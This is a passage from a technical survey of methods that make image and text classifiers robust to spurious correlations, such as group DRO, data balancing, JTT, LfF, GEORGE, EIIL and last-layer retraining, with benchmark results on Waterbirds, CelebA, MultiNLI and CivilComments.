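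The regularisation used a weight-decay coefficient 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, while early stopping ended training on these image datasets after one pass through the data. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but stopping after three passes did. Early-stopped group DRO had an average accuracy about 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than early-stopped ERM.

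The explanation doesn't fit the result on Waterbirds, where group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 17 points even under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues treat the two methods as performing similarly there, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The group weights may have influenced early training, before the model fit the training data perfectly.

#### Allowing for group size

Even with strong weight decay, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but only by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that stands in for this expected gap:

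$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant to be tuned. The best value on Waterbirds was 2. This adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to prioritise the small group after its loss has fallen below the large group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. When C was 4, the adjustment was too strong and performance on the large groups got worse. The same term would not affect ERM, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which model minimises it.

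### Reweighting, oversampling and subsampling

A simpler approach fixes each group's influence before training starts. *Reweighting* weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to its group's size. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. *Oversampling* draws from every group equally often, repeating the rare examples, and on average has the same effect as reweighting. *Subsampling* discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

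For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always gives the same model as group DRO, which adapts its weights during training. For other losses, there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. Inverse group size is only a guess at these weights, and it ignores that some groups are harder to fit than others.

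Drawing training examples equally from each group worked fairly well on images. In a wider search over settings, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On the text dataset MultiNLI, it scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a more thorough comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, repeated every combination five times, and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also added a fourth dataset, **CivilComments**, in which the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or black people. As an alternative that needs no group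 labels in training, they included class balancing, which equalises the labels and ignores the shortcut.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Classes oversampled | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups oversampled | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
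| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On every dataset except MultiNLI, the scores of the three methods that use group labels in training are too close to separate statistically. Subsampling was by far the fastest, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. ERM, in the first row, scored 79.7% on CelebA here but 47.8% in the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues. Some of the benefit credited to robust training can evidently come from using group labels to tune an ordinary model.

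MultiNLI is the exception in both studies. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic there, because only about 7% of the hypotheses contain a negation word. The shortcut can't help with the other 93%, so the network has to learn other features. Subsampling to equal groups would cut the data from 206,175 examples to 9,126 to remove a mild bias. In group DRO, by contrast, the losses determine how much the weights change.

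#### What happens in long training runs

Long training also hurts some methods more than others. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy often peaked early and then declined with oversampling and group DRO, but stayed fairly stable with subsampling. When they allowed only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 12 points for group oversampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

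This fits the maximum-margin account, in which reweighting examples leaves the boundary unchanged but discarding some can move it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails (extreme examples are fairly common). A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one and so has more influence on the boundary, and cutting the groups to the same size removes this imbalance.

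Early stopping makes oversampling behave more like subsampling. When training stops early, the network has trained on nearly all the rare examples, many of them repeatedly, but only some of the common ones. Longer training covers every example, but repeats the rare ones so often that the network can memorise them.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found the same weakness in class balancing. They fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was almost zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. Oversampling or reweighting the smaller class raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes, and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the small group within the smaller class,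 such as blond men, whose pictures appear repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

Idrissi and colleagues advised against subsampling classes because it did badly in their tests. LaBonte and colleagues show that the result depends on whether the larger class contains a small group. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so equalising the classes by subsampling cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the larger class is dark-haired people, who divide almost evenly between men and women. Cutting that class does little harm and raises the share of blond men in the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, so worst-group accuracy improves.

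Their own proposal combines the two techniques. It first discards examples from the larger class until the ratio is perhaps 2 to 1 or 3 to 1, then oversamples the smaller class to balance the two. This was the best form of class balancing on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing among the techniques by worst-*class* accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices.

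Balancing also affects how worst-group accuracy changes with model size. A 2020 study by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger reweighted models did worse on the smallest groups. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the class balancing suited the dataset. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data. Without suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. Pretraining may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

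### Very small groups

Giving more weight to a group of 56 pictures doesn't add any variety to it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection to group methods in general, because a handful of examples covers little of the variety within a group. The problem gets worse with several shortcuts, because the number of groups multiplies. For example, two classes and five yes-or-no attributes make 64 groups.

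*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how group DRO's worst-group accuracy falls as the link between colour and label strengthens. The experiments used a two-class version of the coloured digits with 30,000 training images, a quarter of them deliberately mislabelled, which limits accuracy to about 75%. When colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, the smallest group had 3,002 images and worst-group accuracy was 73.1%. At 95% agreement, the smallest group had 731 images and accuracy was still 70.7%. At 99%, with only 138 images in that group, accuracy dropped to 38.7%.

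#### Shifts within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group will look the same at test time as it did in training, and that only the proportions will change. That is a risky assumption about a group with few examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarged the uncertainty set so that each group's own distribution can shift too. ("Ambiguity set" is another name for an uncertainty set.)

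They measure the shift in the network's representation, the vector z(x) that feeds its final layer. Writing h for that layer, they minimise

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ \max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \,\le\, \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(h(z'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Training moves each example's representation a short distance in the direction that increases its loss, then applies group DRO to the shifted representations. P_g is the distribution of group g, and ε sets the overall amount of movement. The permitted distance is smaller for larger groups, so on Waterbirds it is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. This objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss because some shifted representations may not correspond to any real image.

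To test the idea, Jo and colleagues changed which examples of the smallest group appear in training. In one version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. On that version, group DRO scored 59.8%, down from 89.3% on the original, and the new method scored 72.1%. Jo and colleagues designed these shifts to suit their method, but group DRO's fall of almost 30 points shows how much its usual scores depend on test groups that match the training groups.

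On the original datasets, the gains over group DRO were about a point or less. Label errors also complicate the Waterbirds comparison, since three species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds. Correcting those labels raised group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1%, a far larger gain than most new methods achieve.

#### Using the labels to shape the representation

Park and colleagues use the group labels in a different way. They average the representations of each group. The difference between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a *shortcut direction*, Δ_s, because only the background has changed. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a *core direction*, Δ_c. A linear final layer with weights w then has a worst-group error of

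$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta_s \;-\; w\cdot\Delta_c}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the layer's output within a group. The proof assumes that each group's representations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, that the training data contain almost no conflicting examples, and that the layer relies on the shortcut to some degree. If the layer's output differs by 2s between the two birds and by s between the two backgrounds, the worst-group error is 31%. If the background had no effect, it would be 16%.

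Their method adds two terms to the group DRO loss, one penalising the response to the shortcut direction and the other rewarding the response to the core direction. It helped most when some groups had few or no training examples. On the coloured digits with 99% agreement, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.0%. When one of the four groups was missing from training, it rose from 44.1% to 59.6%. Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples, but the penalty probably still works because examples from the other class show how a change of colour affects the representation.

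Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds behind each training object. The network first learns to give similar representations to versions of the same object, then trains for two passes with equal group weights before group DRO begins. Omitting those two passes lowered the Waterbirds score by about 4.8 points, because group DRO is sensitive to noisy minority examples while the final layer is still untrained. Without the similarity training, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% they report for group DRO alone, so the extra images did not improve on group DRO by themselves.

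The table compares each extension with the group DRO result in the same paper:

| Extension | Test | Group DRO | With extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| | CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| | Waterbirds, shifted group | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| | CelebA, shifted group | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Park and colleagues | Waterbirds | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| | CelebA | 89.0% | 91.4% |
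| | MultiNLI | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| | CivilComments | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Waterbirds | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| | MetaShift (animals in different settings) | 67.1% | 81.7% |
| | NICO++ (objects in different contexts) | 76.1% | 87.4% |

The 12.6-point gain on Waterbirds is mostly due to a weak baseline, since group DRO scores above 90% in the other two papers. On MultiNLI, the extended method reached 76.8%, below the 78.0% that Idrissi and colleagues got with group DRO. The larger gains in unusual conditions, such as shifted or missing groups, are more convincing, though each comes from a single paper.

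### The cost and accuracy of group labels

These methods need group labels, which cost money to collect and may raise privacy problems when the shortcut is a personal attribute such as gender or religion. The labels also have to be accurate. If a random 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labelled as being on land, and about 53 of the 56 waterbirds actually on land would keep their correct label. The group labelled as waterbirds on land, which most needs attention, would then be about half pictures of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works.

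*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) found this vulnerability in theory and experiments on last-layer retraining, which refits only a network's final layer. On several datasets with just 5% noise in the group labels, the paper's method, which doesn't use those labels, outperformed leading methods that do.

Imprecise groups may do less damage than wrong ones. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so a poorer substitute might not work as well.

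Computing time is a lesser concern, but it can matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts more strongly than last-layer retraining but took more computation. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on minority examples from nearly zero to about half, but lost some accuracy on the majority.

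If only some examples can be labelled by group, it may be best to start with the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM chosen with group labels scored 73.5%, so group labels helped more when used only to choose a model than when used only to train one. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives similar advice for a method that uses a small group-labelled set to weight the remaining examples. Corrupting up to 40% of the class labels in the remaining data reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly, so the paper recommends focusing on the quality of the small set.

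A small validation set still needs enough examples of the rare group. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, with backgrounds balanced within each class. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land.

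## Can the groups be found without labels?

People can't label the groups for a shortcut they haven't noticed, but the network's own mistakes may substitute for the labels. If a network learns the shortcut first, early in training it gets most bias-aligned examples right and most bias-conflicting examples wrong. A second network can then be trained with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

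### Learning from a biased network

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first tested when a shortcut does harm. In one version of their Colored MNIST data, colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test set, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, making the digit the shortcut, it scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but it did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the core feature.

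The harmful shortcuts were also visible in the training loss. The loss on aligned images soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and started to fall only later. *Learning from Failure* (LfF) uses this difference by training two networks side by side.

The first network is deliberately biased. Its loss is *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), which favours examples that the network already finds easy. Write p for the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and CE for ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. Then

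$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. An example with p = 0.9 then keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while an example with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Once the network has started to use colour, the images whose colour fits their digit dominate its training, and it relies on colour even more.

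The second network trains on the same images with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a *relative difficulty* weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x) + \text{CE}_D(x)}$$

CE_B is the biased network's loss on the image, and CE_D is the second network's. Suppose most zeros are red. On a red zero, the losses might be 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a weight of 0.1. On a green zero, they might be 3 and 1, which gives a weight of 0.75.

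When 99.5% of the training images were aligned, LfF raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the group labels, scored 59.7%. LfF needed the first network to be deliberately biased. At 99% alignment it scored 74.0%, but only 49.9%, no better than ERM, when the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A network trained that way also learns something about digit shapes, so its losses separate the groups less cleanly. Lee and colleagues later built a feature-swapping method on the same pair of networks.

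### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a simpler procedure, known as JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM, and stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network with ERM on this set.

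The first network has to stop training early because a network that fits all its training data has an empty error set. The best settings were 60 training passes and a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, and one pass and a factor of 50 on CelebA.

#### A worked example

How well this works depends on what ends up in the error set. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for its *precision*, meaning the share of the error set that is bias-conflicting:

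$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the share of training examples that are aligned, and ε is how often the first network's answer differs from the one the shortcut predicts.

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 pictures of birds, 950 aligned and 50 conflicting. If the first network follows the background in 98% of pictures, it misclassifies 49 of the conflicting ones and 19 of the aligned ones, so 49 of its 68 errors are conflicting pictures, a precision of 72%. The table shows this case and two worse ones, with an upweighting factor of 20. The last column gives the accuracy that a background-only rule would have on the second network's training set.

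| First network | Conflicting errors | Aligned errors | Precision | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background in 98% of pictures | 49 | 19 | 72% | 57% |
| Follows the background in 80% of pictures | 40 | 190 | 17% | 85% |
| Has memorised nearly all the pictures | 5 | 0 | 100% | 87% |

Without upweighting, the background rule would score 95% and beat the bird rule from the earlier example, which is 90% accurate. Upweighting the first error set puts the bird rule ahead by a wide margin, but upweighting either of the other two barely puts it ahead.

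A larger factor would not help much with the low-precision error set. The background rule's score could never drop below 83%, because 190 of the 230 upweighted pictures are aligned. With the memorising network, a factor of 200 would bring the score down to 48%, but a large network could memorise five pictures shown 200 times each. The error set therefore also needs high *recall*, that is, it should contain most of the conflicting examples.

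#### Results and what the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with LfF and with CVaR DRO, an older approach that minimises the average loss over whichever fraction of the training examples currently has the highest loss. They tuned all of the methods on a validation set with group labels. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
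|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

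Keeping the error set fixed seems to help. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, but it was 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. This may be why CVaR DRO does worse, since its set of hard examples changes throughout training.

The real error sets had surprisingly low precision. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. On CelebA, blond men made up 9% of the error set.

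The rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group imply that the Waterbirds error set held roughly 260 pictures: 49 waterbirds on land, 70 landbirds on water, 137 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the pictures were therefore bias-aligned, yet the second network still did very well.

This is probably because waterbirds are the rarer class, and the first network misclassified many of them on both backgrounds. Upweighting these mistakes therefore balances the classes as well as the backgrounds. With a factor of 100, waterbirds carry about 67% of the weight among pictures with water and 56% among pictures with land, compared with 85% and 2% in the original data. After upweighting, the background is a weak predictor of the bird's class.

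Two further tests support this reading. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group left worst-group accuracy at 86%. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of groups in the error set and hardly at all on which pictures represent them.

### Clusters and inferred environments

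A network's representation may also reveal the groups. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. If two groups within a class had the same distribution in the representation, the final layer would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the groups are at least partly separable in the representation.

GEORGE trains a network with ERM and clusters the representations of each class separately. It then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the important ones, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters and then filters out those that look spurious.

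GEORGE uses no group labels, even for tuning. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it reached only 53.7%, up from 40.3%, and the cluster that best matched blond men was only about 14% blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image network, the best-matching cluster was 93% blond men and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true labels. But on their other datasets, the pretrained features worked less well than the network's own features.

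Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer environments instead, meaning parts of the training data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label differs in strength. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference network, usually with ERM.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the same output from the reference network goes with different labels in each.
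3. Train a new network on the two environments, using group DRO or *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

If the reference network uses only the background, the split that best satisfies the second step puts aligned pictures in one environment and conflicting pictures in the other. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a simplified version of this step that separated the reference network's errors from its correct answers, much as JTT does.

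EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%. Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL with IRM on a two-class version of the coloured digits, where most test digits have the colour associated with the other class in training. It scored 68.4%, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM using the dataset's own environments.

### When errors point to the wrong examples

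All of these methods except GEORGE rely directly on the first network having learned the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested what happens when it hasn't. In their coloured digits, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. When they reduced the mislabelling to below 10%, shape became the better predictor, and ERM learned shape and did well while EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when they replaced the first network with a hand-written rule that used only colour, so the failure came from that network.

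This failure occurs when ordinary training needed no correction. A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't easily tell whether correction is needed.

Noisy labels cause a different problem because, as Nam and colleagues point out, networks learn wrongly labelled examples late, just as they do bias-conflicting ones. Suppose that 5% of the labels in the 1,000 bird pictures are wrong at random, and that the first network always follows the background. It would misclassify about 48 conflicting pictures with correct labels and about 48 aligned pictures with wrong labels. Half of the error set would be mislabelled, and JTT would repeat those wrong labels many times. With 20% of labels wrong, 190 of the 230 errors would be mislabelled.

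Examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in JTT's error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Non-toxic comments were almost absent from the error set, even though ERM was right on only 74.6% of those that mention black people, one of the groups the shortcut harms. JTT had mostly picked out the rarer class. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset, so JTT's gain there is little evidence that it can find groups.

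### The group labels in the validation set

JTT doesn't use group labels to train either network, but somebody has to choose the number of passes, the upweighting factor, the learning rate and the weight decay. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. They also tried choosing by average validation accuracy, which does not:

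| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When JTT was tuned without group labels, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by half, to below the 47.2% of an ERM model tuned with them. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker weight decay and longer training, and reweighting loses its effect under those conditions.

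A small number of labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 pictures), though it dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled photographs. Labelling therefore takes modest effort, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is.

A validation set can also supply group information without group labels. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has balanced backgrounds, which uncurated data would rarely have. Sohoni and colleagues therefore reweighted the set to match the training data when they selected GEORGE's models. When they left it balanced, still selecting without group labels, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%.

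### What the training data cannot settle

*ZIN* proves that the same inputs and labels can come from processes with different stable features, so even a better algorithm could not, in general, do without such help. The paper illustrates this with two yes-or-no features and two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Process | Environment | Feature A | Feature B |
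|---|---|---|---|
| A is stable | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| A is stable | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| B is stable | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| B is stable | 2 | 70% | 85% |

Merging the two environments gives the same data under both processes. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only A does in 11.25%, only B does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the merged data must treat both processes alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. The stable feature is easy to identify when the environments are marked.

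*ZIN* tested this with coloured digits, taking shape as feature A and colour as feature B. These are the accuracies after the unstable feature's correlation with the label reverses:

| Method | Environments given | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did well when shape was the stable feature and very badly when colour was. Methods such as JTT and EIIL can still be useful, but they usually depend on the shortcut being the easier feature to learn.

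Extra information about each example can resolve the ambiguity. It might be the time or place of a photograph, for instance. *ZIN* proves that its own method, which learns to divide the data into environments using such a variable, finds the stable features if the variable meets two conditions:

- Once the core features are known, the variable gives no further information about the label.
- For every shortcut feature, some division of the data based on the variable changes how that feature relates to the label.

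The proof covers selecting features from a list, under some further assumptions, and the paper shows that both conditions are also necessary. The conditions exclude any variable that directly causes the label or results from it. They also rule out choosing each training example's environment freely, as EIIL does.

In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 47.6% for both ERM and *ZIN* with one extra attribute. *ZIN* reached 63.5% with four extra attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may well depend on whether a person is smiling, so it is doubtful that this test met the first condition.

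The result on satellite data is easier to interpret. The task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 62.5% when the method used climate to infer environments, and 66.1% when it used location. Climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without using either, so its assumption seems to have held on this data.

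### Better guesses and outside information

Several newer methods try to identify the groups more precisely. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) trains a classifier to predict the shortcut. According to Garg and colleagues, this method infers the groups from predictions that vary when the data distribution shifts. Other researchers cluster maps of the image regions that a network relies on.

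Garg and colleagues' own method applies the error-set idea repeatedly to build a tree. Examples that the network classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one, and each branch can split again. The finished network keeps the tree, so it can also assign a new picture to a branch. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. The method uses the lowest accuracy among its inferred groups to decide when to stop splitting, which requires no group labels.

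Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, object that errors and high losses can come from label noise or ordinary difficulty as well as from reliance on a shortcut. Their method, CHORD, compares several representations of the same examples, some of them from other pretrained networks. In each representation, it marks the examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own. It then suppresses the differences between marked and unmarked examples in the original network's representation. When CHORD retrains the final layer, it gives extra weight only to marked examples that move back to their labelled class. This should filter out some of the noise, since a mislabelled example is less likely to move back. CHORD uses no group labels, and on four standard benchmarks it had the highest worst-group accuracy among the compared methods that don't use them.

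*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the training images by features from a pretrained network and trains an image generator to produce images from each cluster. The generator then adds images from rare clusters to the training data. It also produces a balanced artificial validation set for refitting the final layer. Without any group labels, SAGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. The best earlier methods in the paper's comparison that used no group labels scored 88.7%, 78.0% and 73.5%.

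These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the pretrained networks and the generator learned from other data. SAGE's CelebA score has a precedent, since GEORGE reached 87.3% with pretrained features in 2020. But pretrained features made GEORGE worse on other datasets, and choosing the right features for each dataset could require group labels. SAGE's good results on three datasets are therefore more encouraging than its CelebA score alone.

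*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still requires a validation set with group labels, but is designed to use it better. During training, the method divides the examples into two environments according to how clearly the network's current representation favours the correct class. It also saves several versions of the network, refits the final layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and then chooses the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to labels. Refitting before choosing makes a difference because a network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core features.

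## Do networks that rely on a shortcut still learn the right features?

Networks that rely on a shortcut often still learn the right features. A network's final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may have no features that respond to the bird, or it may have them but give more weight to the background. Incorrect weighting is much easier to repair than missing features, because only the final layer has to change.

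In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
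|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any bias-conflicting pictures, yet on grey backgrounds it did about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on its predictions. The last row shows that an unfamiliar background can also cause errors, even though the network could not have learned to associate it with a label.

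The network's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and combines them only at the end.

### Decoding the core feature

Pretraining complicates this result, because the networks may have had useful bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on *Dominoes* pictures, which are stacked pairs of images like those that Shah and colleagues used. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut. The bottom image defines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

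To find out what the representation contained, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using a group-balanced set of pictures. If this classifier is accurate on new pictures, the core feature can be *decoded*, meaning the representation contains it in a form that a final layer can use.

At 95% and 99% agreement, decoding worked almost as well as training a network without the shortcut, for all three kinds of bottom image. At 100%, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%, but decoding was still accurate for the digits and clothing. It failed for cars and trucks.

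As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to tell 0 from 1, then used its features to classify the bottom images. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, against 50% for guessing. Dominoes networks trained with a perfect shortcut did clearly better than this control only on the digits, at 99%. Their success with clothing is therefore weak evidence that they had learned about clothing, since features learned from zeros and ones work about as well.

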